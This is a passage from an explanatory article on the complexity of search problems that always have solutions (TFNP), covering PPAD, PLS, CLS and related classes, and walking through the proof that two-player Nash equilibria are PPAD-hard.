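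If the promise is false, some pair of points proves it. Suppose the promise is that f(x) = 1 − x is a contraction on the numbers from 0 to 1, with c = 1/2. The function swaps 0 and 1, so these two points end up as far apart as before. This pair is a violation solution, an accepted answer showing that the promise is false. The task is now to find either a fixed point or a violation. Fearnley and colleagues use functions made of linear pieces, because the fixed point of a more general contraction may be irrational and therefore impossible to write down exactly.

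A solver for the total problem may return a violation instead of the fixed point the user may want. It may also return a fixed point when the promise is false, so a fixed point doesn't confirm that the function is a contraction. For example, 1 − x has the fixed point 1/2 but is not a contraction. If the promise is true, however, there are no violations, and the solver has to return a fixed point. A solver for the total problem therefore also solves the promise problem. Since the total problem is in TFNP, neither problem is NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

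The same method doesn't work for formulas that are promised to be satisfiable, because it would need a short, checkable proof of unsatisfiability whenever the promise is false. Such proofs exist for all unsatisfiable formulas only if NP = coNP. Under the usual assumption that NP ≠ coNP, a promise therefore rules out NP-hardness if solutions are easy to check and every failure of the promise has a short certificate.

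There may be several kinds of certificate that an input breaks a promise. Fearnley and colleagues discuss a problem whose input includes a matrix that is promised to be a P-matrix, which means that if we keep any set of rows and the columns with the same numbers, the determinant of what remains is positive. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) breaks the promise, and one certificate is its determinant, −3. Another is the vector (1, −1), which the matrix turns into (−1, 1), because a P-matrix never reverses the signs of a nonzero vector like this. For large matrices, nobody knows a fast way to convert one kind of certificate into the other, so the total problems that accept different kinds may differ in difficulty. The choice makes no difference for inputs that keep the promise.

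*Computational Complexity of the α-Ham-Sandwich Problem* (2020) calls a reduction from X to Y promise-preserving if it turns every instance of X without violations into an instance of Y without violations. If a fast algorithm for Y works only when Y's promise holds, such a reduction lets us use it to solve X whenever X's promise holds. An ordinary reduction between the total versions might give the algorithm an instance with violations, on which it could fail.

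The algorithm in *Polynomial-time computation of ℓ<sub>p</sub>-contraction fixed points for even p* (2026) can use violation solutions to continue its search. Even when its own input keeps every promise, it may call a subroutine on a function that breaks the subroutine's promise, and the subroutine then returns a violation. According to the paper, theorists have mostly treated violation solutions as a formality that makes a problem fit the definition of TFNP.

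### Testing the claim that a safe policy exists

Suppose a supplier says that a safe policy exists for a warehouse robot. To determine whether finding one could be NP-hard, we should ask who guarantees that one exists, for which warehouses, and whether anyone can check the guarantee.

If the supplier guarantees that a safe policy exists only for its own customers' warehouses, the guarantee is a promise. An algorithm that relies on this promise might still solve an NP-hard problem. If safety is easy to check, we could run the algorithm on any warehouse for its stated running time and check whether the output is a safe policy.

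A theorem about all warehouses is stronger, but it may not cover every requirement. If the robot can always stand still, and standing still never hurts anyone, then every warehouse has a safe policy that is trivial to find. But the customer presumably also wants the robot to deliver parcels. Requiring fifty parcels an hour excludes the policy that the theorem guarantees, just as requiring a minimum payoff of 2 excluded the equilibrium in which both players play f.

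The guarantee also has to apply to the policy the robot ends up with. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) study agents that learn by copying experts who play a Nash equilibrium. Even if the agents match the experts perfectly in every situation the experts encounter, they may behave badly in other situations, and an opponent may be able to exploit this by steering the game into those situations.

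Sometimes the existence of a solution depends on an assumption about every situation that could arise. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) study correlated equilibria with cost limits in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*. They assume that every player can always stay within the limits, whatever the others do. This holds if each player has an action with no reward and no cost. They treat the assumption as a promise because it is unclear how to check it in polynomial time. They note that a formally total version of the problem would have to accept violations of the assumption as solutions.

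For the warehouse, a violation would be a proof that no safe policy exists, such as a corner the robot has to pass where a forklift can hit it whatever it does. If every warehouse without a safe policy has a short proof of this kind, and safe policies are easy to check, then finding a policy or a proof is in TFNP, so it is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP. If some warehouses have neither a safe policy nor a short proof that there is none, the problem may be NP-hard, but proving this would still take a reduction.

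## Which complexity classes are used instead?

If we can't use SAT to measure the hardness of total search problems, the ideal replacement would be a TFNP-complete problem, meaning a problem in TFNP to which every other problem in TFNP reduces. Nobody has found one, and there is a specific reason to doubt that one exists.

### Why TFNP seems to have no complete problem

NP has a complete problem that is easy to construct. The input consists of a checking program, a string x and a time limit, and the question is whether the program accepts x together with some y within the limit. Any problem in NP reduces to this one, because we can use that problem's own checker as the program. Every input is valid, because any program that exceeds the time limit is stopped.

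The same construction for TFNP would have to admit only checkers that accept at least one y for every x. For example, a checker could take an even number x greater than 2 and accept a prime y if x − y is also prime. For x = 100 it accepts 3, because 97 is prime. Goldbach's conjecture is that this checker accepts some y for every such x, and running it on a billion inputs wouldn't settle the conjecture. Papadimitriou points out that the general question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every checker whether the problem it defines is total. He calls TFNP a semantic class because membership depends on how a program behaves on all inputs. Such classes tend not to have complete problems. Goldberg and Papadimitriou cite oracles relative to which two similar classes have none, and a similar result by Pudlák for TFNP itself.

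An unconditional proof that TFNP has no complete problem would prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every problem in TFNP can be solved in polynomial time, so they all reduce to one another and each is complete.

In 1994, Papadimitriou grouped total search problems by the argument that proves a solution exists. Many existence theorems rest on one of a few simple facts about finite graphs (networks of nodes and edges). For each fact, he defined a search problem whose input is a small circuit that computes the neighbours of any node in an exponentially large graph. The fact guarantees a solution for every circuit, so there is no need to check totality case by case. The corresponding class consists of all TFNP problems that reduce to this search problem, which is therefore complete for the class.

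### Following a line: PPAD

The complete problem for PPAD is End-of-Line. Its input is two circuits, S (successor) and P (predecessor), which define a directed graph on the strings of n bits. There is an edge from x to a different string y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Because an edge requires both conditions, each string has at most one edge in and one edge out, so the graph contains only lines, loops and isolated strings. The string 00…0 must be the start of a line, which we can check by running the circuits. The task is to find any other start or end of a line.

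Take n = 3 and these circuits:

| x | S(x) | P(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 |
| 101 | 011 | 000 |
| 011 | 011 | 101 |
| 110 | 111 | 110 |
| 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 001, 010, 100 | x itself | x itself |

The graph has the line 000 → 101 → 011 and a separate line 110 → 111. Formally, x is a solution if P(S(x)) ≠ x, or if x is not 000 and S(P(x)) ≠ x. Since P(S(011)) = P(011) = 101, 011 is a solution, and so is 111 for the same reason. Since S(P(110)) = S(110) = 111, 110 is a solution too. The isolated strings are not solutions because they satisfy both P(S(x)) = x and S(P(x)) = x. If we changed S(001) to 101, there would still be no edge from 001 to 101, since P(101) is 000, but 001 would become a solution because P(S(001)) would be 000.

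A solution always exists because the line that starts at 00…0 has to end somewhere. It can't return to a string it has already passed, since that string would then have two edges in, and it can't return to 00…0, which has none. In the example we reach the end after two steps. With n = 100, a line through half of all strings has about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> steps, far too many to follow. Some circuits allow a shortcut. For example, if S adds 1 to a binary number until it reaches some limit, we can read the limit off the circuit and jump to the end. A fast algorithm for End-of-Line would need a shortcut for every pair of circuits.

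110 and 111 count as solutions even though they are not on the line from 000. Papadimitriou shows that requiring the end of that particular line would make the problem as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Bennett had shown how to make such computations reversible, so that each state of the computer has at most one successor and one predecessor. The states of a computation then form a line, and its far end contains the result. It is easy to check that a proposed end is an end of some line, but there is no obvious quick way to check that it lies on the right one.

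PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument on directed graphs". It contains the problems of finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Both are PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for either would give a fast one for End-of-Line.

### Shaking hands: PPA

Every graph has an even number of nodes with odd degree (number of edges), because each edge adds two to the sum of the degrees. This is the handshaking lemma, and it implies that a graph with one odd-degree node has another. Leaf is the complete problem for PPA, the class based on this lemma. A circuit lists at most two neighbours for each string of n bits, and 00…0 has exactly one neighbour. The task is to find another string with exactly one. Papadimitriou shows that allowing polynomially many neighbours doesn't enlarge the class, because any node can be split into nodes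 with two edges each, plus one node with a single edge if its degree is odd.

A natural member of PPA comes from Smith's theorem about round trips that visit every town once. If every town has an odd number of roads, then the number of such trips that use any given road is even, so each trip implies a second one. Suppose there is a road between every two of the towns A, B, C and D, and we know the trip A–D–C–B–A. To find another trip that uses the road between A and B, we first drop that road, which leaves the route A–D–C–B. We then repeatedly connect the last town to an earlier one and drop a road to break the resulting loop:

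A–D–C–B, then A–D–B–C, then A–C–B–D, then A–C–D–B.

The last route ends in B, so adding the dropped road back gives the trip A–C–D–B–A. Each intermediate route allows two moves, one of which undoes the previous step, while the first and last routes allow only one. The routes are therefore the nodes of a line, as in Leaf, and the line's length can be exponential in the number of towns.

In End-of-Line, a solver that lands in the middle of a line can tell which way is forward, but on Smith's line it can't tell which of the two moves leads away from the start. Ignoring the directions in an End-of-Line graph gives a Leaf graph with the same solutions, so PPAD lies inside PPA. Buss (2016), in *Nonconstructive Proofs of Existence for Provably Total Search Problems*, listed as open whether Smith's problem also belongs to PPAD and whether it is PPA-complete.

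Some fair division problems are PPA-complete. For example, suppose a sequence of training images contains an even number of each of k kinds. We can always cut it in at most k places and sort the pieces into two sets that each contain half of the images of every kind. With the sequence cat, cat, dog, dog, we cut after the first cat and after the first dog. The middle piece then contains one cat and one dog, and so do the two outer pieces together. In 1994, Papadimitriou placed this problem in PPAD, based on a claim about Tucker's lemma, the theorem behind it. Buss corrects the claim, noting that the 1994 argument showed only that the search problem for Tucker's lemma is at least as hard as PPAD. Aisenberg, Bonet and Buss later proved that this search problem is PPA-complete.

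### Too many pigeons: PPP and PWPP

The class PPP is based on the pigeonhole principle. The input of its complete problem, Pigeon, is a circuit that maps 2<sup>n</sup> inputs to at most 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 outputs, and the task is to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. For example, any 50 files that total less than a petabyte (10<sup>15</sup> bytes) include two different sets of files with the same total size. There are 2<sup>50</sup> sets, or about 1.13 × 10<sup>15</sup>, and at most 10<sup>15</sup> possible totals, so two sets must have the same total, but this proof doesn't show which two.

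End-of-Line reduces to Pigeon by mapping each string to its successor if it has one, and to itself otherwise. In the 3-bit example, no string maps to 000, so eight strings share at most seven outputs. The collisions are 101 with 011, which both map to 011, and 110 with 111, which both map to 111. Each collision identifies the end of a line, so PPAD lies inside PPP. Collisions do not identify the start of a stray line, such as 110. The stricter problem that accepts only ends defines the class PPADS, which lies between PPAD and PPP.

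PWPP is the version of PPP in which there are at least twice as many inputs as outputs. More than half of all inputs therefore share their output with another input, whereas Pigeon may have only one collision, but two inputs picked at random still rarely collide. The natural example is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint. If the fingerprints have 256 bits, at least two of the 2<sup>257</sup> files that are 257 bits long must share one. Someone who could find collisions might publish a harmless AI model, wait for others to approve its fingerprint, and then swap in a different model with the same fingerprint. Fleming and colleagues note that if collision-resistant hash functions exist, PWPP is hard even on average.

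### Going downhill: PLS

PLS stands for "polynomial local search" and dates from 1988. It rests on the fact that every finite directed graph without cycles has a sink, a node with no edge out. In LocalOpt, which is complete for PLS, a circuit V assigns a value to each string and a circuit S proposes a next string. The task is to find a string x whose proposed successor has no lower value, so that V(S(x)) ≥ V(x). Such an x must exist because the value can't keep falling forever. Unlike in End-of-Line, paths may merge, and no circuit computes the previous string.

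One PLS-complete problem is finding a stable state of a Hopfield network, an early kind of neural network. The network has units with state +1 or −1 and weighted links between them. Its energy is minus the sum, over all links, of the weight times the product of the two states. For example, suppose a network has three units a, b and c, with weight 3 between a and b, 2 between b and c, and −1 between a and c. If a and c are +1 and b is −1, the energy is 6. Flipping b lowers it to −4. No single flip can then lower it further, so the network is stable.

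Every network has a stable state, since each improving flip lowers the energy and there are finitely many states. With 1,000 units and whole-number weights between −10 and 10, each improving flip lowers the energy by at least 2, so flipping one unit at a time reaches a stable state within about five million flips. But a weight with 100 digits takes little space to write down, and with such weights the number of flips may be exponential.

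Finding a pure Nash equilibrium of a congestion game is also PLS-complete. In a congestion game, many players choose routes, and each route gets slower as more players use it. Any player who gains by switching routes also lowers a shared quantity that corresponds to the energy.

### Gradient descent: CLS

Several important problems belong to both PPAD and PLS. Such a problem is unlikely to be complete for either class, because that class would then be contained in the other. The only complete problems known for the intersection PPAD ∩ PLS used to be artificial. For example, the input might be an End-of-Line instance and an unrelated LocalOpt instance, and a solution to either would be a valid answer. In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou therefore introduced the class CLS ("continuous local search"). In its complete problem, a continuous function g moves each point of a cube to another point,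 a continuous function p gives each point a height, and the task is to find a point x with p(g(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε. They conjectured that CLS was smaller than PPAD ∩ PLS.

The conjecture was wrong. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, proved that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS. Gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks. To make a function f small, it repeatedly replaces a point x with

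x − η∇f(x),

where the gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction of steepest ascent and η is a step size. If a step leaves the permitted region, the method moves to the nearest point inside. We can stop when a step lowers f by at most ε, which makes the task a case of local search and puts it in PLS. Or we can stop when a step moves the point by at most ε, which makes the task a search for an approximate fixed point and puts it in PPAD. The paper proves that the two versions are equivalent and that both are complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, even for functions of two variables that each range from 0 to 1. Since gradient descent is a special case of continuous local search, CLS has to contain all of PPAD ∩ PLS.

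The proof combines an End-of-Line instance and a PLS instance into a function on a square, so that every stopping point gives a solution to one of them. The End-of-Line strings sit along the diagonal in numerical order, and paths between them represent the edges. The function falls along an edge to a larger number and rises along an edge to a smaller one. Ends of lines create stopping points, as intended. But in the 3-bit example, the line goes from 0 to 5 and then to 3, so the function falls on the way to 5 and rises afterwards. This creates an unwanted stopping point at 5, since the string 101 is not a solution. At each such point, the proof inserts a labyrinth that encodes the PLS instance, so that finding the stopping point requires solving that instance.

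These points, called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points, are either stationary points, where the gradient is zero, or points on the boundary where any further improvement would leave the region. They need not be minima. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function x<sup>3</sup> is smallest at −1, but gradient descent from 1/2 with η = 0.1 slowly approaches the stationary point 0. If it stops once its steps are as short as ε = 0.001, it ends just below 0.058. Finding a true local minimum is harder, and no polynomial-time algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. Without a boundary, a stationary point may not exist, and Fearnley and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

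The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training is slow. If f lies between 0 and 1 and each step lowers it by more than ε = 0.001, gradient descent stops within 1,000 steps, however many variables there are. The problem is hard only if ε may be exponentially small, such as 2<sup>−100</sup>. That number takes about a hundred bits to write down, but gradient descent could take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps to stop. At that precision, the theorem applies to every algorithm, not just gradient descent. If any algorithm always found a stopping point in polynomial time, then given any End-of-Line instance and any LocalOpt instance, we could quickly solve at least one. For convex functions, whose stationary points are all minima, fast methods exist even at this precision.

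In *Further Collapses in TFNP*, Göös, Hollender and colleagues (2022) proved that a still simpler problem is complete for CLS, namely End-of-Line with an extra circuit V, the potential, whose value must rise along every edge. The class this problem defines, EOPL, had looked smaller than CLS, and the team had spent nine months trying to prove that the two classes differ.

### A single line: UEOPL

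UEOPL is meant for problems whose solution is unique if the input satisfies some promise. Its complete problem is End-of-Line with a potential, except that a solver may also answer with a pair of strings whose potentials prove that there is more than one line. In the 3-bit example, suppose the potentials along the main line are 0, 1 and 2, and the strings 110 and 111 on the stray line have potentials 1 and 2. Then 101 and 110 both have potential 1. A single line with a rising potential can't contain both, so this pair is a violation solution. Without the stray line, the only answer is 011. Such pairs matter because a solver may find two strings in the middle of different lines without being near any end.

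The contraction problem from the previous section belongs to UEOPL if the function is made of linear pieces. Solving discounted games also belongs to UEOPL. In these games, two opponents move a token between states, each move transfers money between them, and later payments count for less. To find the value of each state, we can start with guesses and update them by looking one move ahead. If payments lose a tenth of their weight with every move, each update shrinks the largest error by at least a tenth, so the update is a contraction whose fixed point gives the true values. This method is fast for a discount of a tenth, but it can take exponentially many updates if the discount is as small as 2<sup>−100</sup>.

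These games have a unique solution for every input, without any promise, so Fearnley and colleagues, who introduced UEOPL in 2018, doubt that the games are complete for that class. The following table gives one example for each class. The examples for PPAD, PPA, PLS and CLS are complete for their classes.

| Existence argument | Class | Complete problem | AI-related example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line that starts somewhere has another end | PPAD | End-of-Line | Equilibrium strategies for two agents |
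| The number of odd-degree nodes is even | PPA | Leaf | Splitting a sequence of training images evenly with few cuts |
| More pigeons than holes | PPP | Pigeon | Two sets of training files with the same total size |
| At least twice as many pigeons as holes | PWPP | Pigeon with half as many outputs as inputs | Two AI models with the same fingerprint |
| A finite graph without loops has a sink | PLS | LocalOpt | A stable state of a Hopfield network |
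| A line with a rising potential has another end | CLS | End-of-Line with a potential | A point where gradient descent stops |
| The same, with only one line unless the input breaks a promise | UEOPL | The same, where proof of a second line is also an answer | State values in a discounted game between two agents |

### How the classes relate

UEOPL lies inside CLS, which equals PPAD ∩ PLS. PPAD lies inside PPA and PPP, and PWPP also lies inside PPP. According to Fleming and colleagues, UEOPL lies inside all the other standard classes. UEOPL-hardness is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness, because a fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem would solve every problem in UEOPL, but a fast algorithm for a UEOPL-complete problem might not solve every problem in PPAD. Evidence that UEOPL contains hard problems also applies to the larger classes.

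The inclusions also help to classify new problems. Tarski's theorem guarantees a fixed point for any monotone function on a grid, where monotone means that raising the input's coordinates never lowers any coordinate of the output. Other researchers had shown by separate arguments that finding such a fixed point is in PPAD and in PLS. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* that the problem is therefore in CLS, because CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

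A proof that two of these classes differ would also prove that P ≠ NP. Theorists can still prove separations in the black-box model, where an algorithm can query S or P at any string but can't look inside the circuits. *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP* (Göös, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) shows that in this model PPP doesn't contain PLS and UEOPL doesn't contain EOPL. Together with earlier results, this means that the only inclusions among PPAD, PPA, PPP and PLS in the black-box model are those of PPAD in PPA and PPP.

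These separations come from the study of proof length. We can write "this graph has no solution" as a formula, which is unsatisfiable because the problem is total. In the black-box model, a problem is in PLS exactly when its formulas have simple refutations in resolution, a proof system whose only rule derives C ∨ D from C ∨ a and D ∨ ¬a. Other classes correspond to other proof systems, so we can show that a problem lies outside a class by proving that its formulas have no simple refutations in the matching system.

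A black-box separation doesn't settle the original question, because a reduction that uses the circuits' internal structure could still exist. But every known inclusion, even the unexpected one for CLS, also holds in the black-box model, so a black-box separation shows that existing techniques can't prove the corresponding inclusion.

*Randomized separations in black-box TFNP* (2026) strengthens the known separations that start from PPP, PPA or PPAD to rule out randomized reductions too. *Hierarchies within TFNP* (2025) shows that any problem that reduces to PPA or PLS through repeated calls to a solver already belongs to that class, but that this fails for PPP in the black-box model.

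Some total problems fit none of these classes well. Factoring reduces to problems in PPA and PPP, but only by randomised reductions. Goldberg and Papadimitriou also mention the problem of finding a prime between n and 2n. Such a prime always exists, but nobody had placed the problem in any of the five classes PPAD, PPADS, PPA, PPP and PLS. They proposed a larger class that contains all five and is based on finding the error in a long false proof.

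### Exact solutions: FIXP

Irrational solutions, such as the exact equilibria of some three-player games, fall outside TFNP. A simpler example of an irrational solution comes from the function 1 − x<sup>2</sup>, which maps the numbers from 0 to 1 to themselves. Its only fixed point in that range is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP for such problems. It contains the search problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a continuous function, given by a circuit that can add, multiply, divide and take maxima and minima. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a game with three or more players is FIXP-complete. If the circuit may multiply only by constants, the function consists of linear pieces and has a fixed point with rational coordinates. The fixed point of 1 − x/2, for example, is 2/3. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that these restricted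 problems are exactly those in PPAD.

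## How does a hardness proof for a guaranteed solution work?

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, but theorists took more than a decade to prove that it is PPAD-hard, meaning every problem in PPAD reduces to it. In September 2005, the first version of *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* proved hardness for games with four or more players, and others soon extended the result to three. Researchers had expected two-player games to be easier, since they always have an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions. A few months later, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved hardness for two-player games too. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) gives the full proof.

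The proof reduces End-of-Line to the problem of finding an equilibrium. In End-of-Line, we know where one line starts and must find another end of a line. A function f turns the circuits S and P, which define the lines, into a game. A function g turns any equilibrium of that game into a solution of the End-of-Line instance.

Every instance of both problems has a solution, so g never has to output "no solution". The reduction therefore avoids the obstacle to reducing from SAT, and it does not imply that NP = coNP.

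The reduction has five steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How a solution goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The circuits S and P | A colouring of a huge grid | Three colours meet only at the end of a line |
| 2 | The colouring | A continuous function on a square | A fixed point lies only where three colours meet |
| 3 | The function | A circuit whose output feeds back into its input | The input values are the coordinates of an approximate fixed point |
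| 4 | The circuit | A game with a few players for each gate | A player's probability of choosing action 1 is the value of a wire |
| 5 | The game with many players | A game with two players | Each pair of actions encodes one of the probabilities |

### Drawing the lines

The 3-bit example from the previous section has the lines 000 → 101 → 011 and 110 → 111, or 0 → 5 → 3 and 6 → 7 in decimal. Goldberg explains how to draw them on a grid as thin strips, red on one side and yellow on the other, against a black background. Each string on a line gets a short horizontal piece of strip near the bottom of the grid. For the edge 0 → 5, the strip goes up from the right end of piece 0, runs across, and comes down at the left end of piece 5. Each edge from i to j runs across at its own height, for example i + 8j, which puts 0 → 5 at height 40, 5 → 3 at 29, and 6 → 7 at 62.

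The grid is far too large to draw when the strings are long, but a small circuit can compute the colour of any point. For example, only the edge 5 → 3 can run across at height 29, because 29 = 5 + 8 × 3. The circuit checks whether this edge exists by running S on 101 and P on 011.

Along a strip, red touches yellow and each touches black, but all three colours meet only at the ends. The start of the line from 000 doesn't count as an end, because its strip begins in the corner of the grid, where the left edge, which is always red, meets the bottom edge, which is always yellow.

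Strips can also cross, which could make three colours meet in the wrong place. In the example, the strip for 0 → 5 comes down through the strip for 5 → 3. The construction avoids this problem by reconnecting the four arms of the crossing so that the two strips turn away from each other. The strip from 0 now leads directly to 3, and the part through 5 becomes a closed loop. This changes the lines, but their ends are still at 3, 6 and 7, and only the ends matter. In three dimensions strips can pass over one another, which is why the original proof for games with more players used a cube.

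Any colouring of the grid with a red left edge, a yellow bottom edge and black on the other two sides has a small square with all three colours. This follows from Sperner's lemma of 1928. The one-dimensional version is easy to solve. If a row of points starts red and ends black, we can find two neighbouring points of different colours by repeatedly checking the middle point and keeping a half whose ends have different colours. Goldberg notes that this kind of search no longer works on a two-dimensional grid.

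### From colours to a function

The second step assigns a direction to each colour. Red points move right by a small multiple of (1, 0), yellow points move up by the same multiple of (0, 1), and black points move down and left by the same multiple of (−1, −1). Each direction leads away from the edges of its colour, so no point leaves the square.

Near a border between colours, the function takes a weighted average of their directions, which makes it continuous. An average of two of the directions is never zero. For example, red and yellow give a move up and to the right, and any mixture of red and black has a downward part. All three directions can cancel out, since (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0). The function therefore has a fixed point only where all three colours meet, which is at the end of a line.

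### A circuit that feeds back into itself

The third step is to write the function as a circuit that works with numbers between 0 and 1. The gates can add, subtract, multiply by a constant, compare two numbers and perform logical operations. The circuit first uses comparisons to find the binary digits of a point's coordinates. For 0.6, the first digit is 1 because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 and doubling the result gives 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so the second digit is 0. Logical gates then run S and P on these digits to find the point's colour, and arithmetic gates add the step for that colour to the coordinates.

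Finally, we connect the output back to the input. This gives what Chen and colleagues call a generalised circuit, which is a circuit that may contain loops. A solution assigns a value to every wire so that every gate is correct up to a small error. An ordinary circuit is easy to solve because we can choose any input and compute the remaining values in order. With the loop, the values are consistent only if the input is an approximate fixed point of the function.

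The coordinates in a two-dimensional grid may need hundreds of binary digits, so even a tiny error could change the colour. Chen and colleagues therefore fold the grid into one with many dimensions, each only eight points wide. For example, a grid with 2<sup>300</sup> points can have 100 dimensions, so each coordinate needs only three binary digits. This change lets them prove that the problem is hard even if the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game, whereas the 2005 proof needed an exponentially small error.

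### Gates made of players

In the fourth step, each wire of the circuit becomes a player with two actions, 0 and 1. The probability that the player chooses 1 is the wire's value. The payoffs make the players behave like gates.

In a NOT gate, player u represents the input and player v the output. Suppose u plays 1 with probability p. Player v earns 1 if the two actions differ and 0 otherwise, so v earns p on average from action 0 and 1 − p from action 1:

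| p | v earns from 0 | v earns from 1 | Best response of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 1 or any mixture |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Player u earns nothing from this gate, so v's choice does not affect u. Each player is the output of only one gate and gets payoffs only from that gate, so we can check each gate separately.

Now suppose the players tolerate an error of ε = 0.1, so they may use any action that earns within 0.1 of the best one. Theorists call the result a well-supported ε-approximate equilibrium. Player v must play 0 if p exceeds 1 − p by more than 0.1, which means p > 0.55, and must play 1 if p < 0.45. If p is between 0.45 and 0.55, v may play anything.

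An addition gate needs an extra player, the helper. Suppose the two input players choose 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. If the helper chooses 1, it earns the sum of these probabilities, 0.5. If it chooses 0, it earns the probability that the output player chooses 1. The output player earns 1 for matching the helper's action. If the output player chose 1 with probability 0.6, the helper would choose 0, and the output player would then also choose 0, contradicting the 0.6. If the probability were 0.4, both players would switch to 1. The probability must therefore be 0.5, which requires the helper to choose each action half the time.

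Like the NOT gate at p = 0.5, a gate that compares two numbers can output anything when the numbers are equal. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* calls such comparators brittle and points out that no gadget can avoid this. If a gadget always made v play 1 when p ≤ 0.5 and 0 when p > 0.5, we could add another that makes u copy v. If v plays 1, then p = 1, so v has to play 0. If v plays 0, then p = 0, so v has to play 1. The game would have no equilibrium, which Nash's theorem rules out. With the real NOT gate, both players choose each action with probability 1/2.

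Brittle comparators cause mistakes when a point lies on the border between two cells of the grid. The proofs handle this by computing the colour at many points close together and averaging the steps. Only a few of these points can lie near a border, so the mistakes have little effect on the average.

### Merging the players into two

The game now has a huge number of players, but each player's payoff depends on only a few others. To get down to three players, the original proof divides the players into groups, and one new player acts for each group. This grouping method seemed not to work for two players, which was one reason to expect two-player games to be easier.

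Chen and colleagues give both players two actions for each of the circuit's K wires. The first player's probabilities represent the values of the wires, and the second player acts as the helper for every gate. To keep the players from ignoring some of the wires, the game is designed so that whenever both choose actions for the same wire, the first player gains 2K<sup>3</sup> and the second loses the same amount. The payoffs from the gates add at most 1.

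With K = 10 wires, the prize is 2,000. Suppose the first player put a weight of 0.102 on one wire and 0.1 on another. The second player would lose about 204 on average by choosing the first wire and 200 by choosing the second, and the gates can't make up for the difference, so the second player would never choose the first wire. The first player could then earn almost nothing from it and would drop it too, which contradicts the weight of 0.102. Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove that both players give each wire a weight between 0.099 and 0.101.

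For each wire, the first player splits a weight of about 0.1 between two actions, and the weight on the first action is the wire's value. Values range from 0 to about 0.1, and the gates work as before on this smaller scale. For example, an addition gate with inputs 0.02 and 0.03 outputs 0.05, with an error of at most 0.001.

In a two-player game, a player's average payoff from an action is a weighted sum of the other player's probabilities. Gadgets can therefore add the values on wires and multiply them by constants, but they can't multiply two of these values together. Goldberg explains that this takes three players. The two-player proof works because its circuits don't need to multiply two values.

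We translate an equilibrium back by reading the coordinates of a point off the first player's probabilities, finding the nearby place where all the colours meet, and working out which string has a strip ending there. In the example, this string is 011, 110 or 111. These steps take polynomial time and work for every equilibrium, which completes the reduction.

### Pure-Circuit

These proofs show that equilibria are hard to find if the permitted error is very small. In 2018 Rubinstein proved that generalised circuits are hard to solve for some constant error, but the proof gives only an extremely small constant. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) presents a simpler source problem that gives a much larger constant.

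In a Pure-Circuit instance, every wire has the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ stands for an unusable value. In the NOT gate above, a player who always chooses the same action represents 0 or 1, and a player who mixes represents ⊥. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, but may output anything if its input is ⊥. Three NOT gates in a ring can't all be correct if every wire is 0 or 1, but they are all correct if every wire is ⊥.

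If all gates were of this kind, we could solve every circuit by setting all wires to ⊥. Pure-Circuit therefore has a PURIFY gate with one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1, but the gate doesn't specify which output or which value.

Two players, v and w, can act as the outputs of a PURIFY gate. Suppose the input player chooses 1 with probability p:

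- v earns (1 − p)/3 from action 0 and p from action 1.
- w earns 1 − p from action 0 and p/3 from action 1.

At p = 0.5, v earns 1/6 from action 0 and 1/2 from action 1, while w earns 1/2 from action 0 and 1/6 from action 1. With any tolerance ε below 1/3, v has to play 1 and w has to play 0, so their outputs differ but neither is ⊥. At p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, v may mix because its actions earn about 0.23 and 0.3, which differ by less than ε. But w still has to play 0, which earns 0.7, because action 1 earns only 0.1.

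A tree of PURIFY gates can turn one wire into many copies. Once a value is 0 or 1, every copy made from it has that same value, so at most one copy is ⊥. These mostly usable copies replace the averaging in the earlier proofs.

Deligkas and colleagues use this to prove that Pure-Circuit is PPAD-complete. They start from a grid in which every point has a label, "up" or "down", for each coordinate. The label is always "up" at the lowest value of the coordinate and "down" at the highest. The task is to find a group of neighbouring points that includes both labels for every coordinate. The circuit does the following:

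1. It stores each coordinate of a point as a row of bits, where the number of 1s is the coordinate, and makes many copies with PURIFY gates.
2. It computes the labels of all copies, writing 1 for "up" and 0 for "down".
3. For each coordinate, it sorts the labels so that the few unusable ones end up close together.
4. It picks labels that are far apart in the sorted list and feeds them back as the bits of the point.

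At most one of the bits picked for each coordinate can be ⊥, so all copies without a ⊥ represent neighbouring points. If these copies were all labelled "up" for some coordinate, the circuit would feed back only 1s. That would put the points at the highest value of that coordinate, where the label is "down", which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that they can't all be labelled "down", so the copies solve the original problem.

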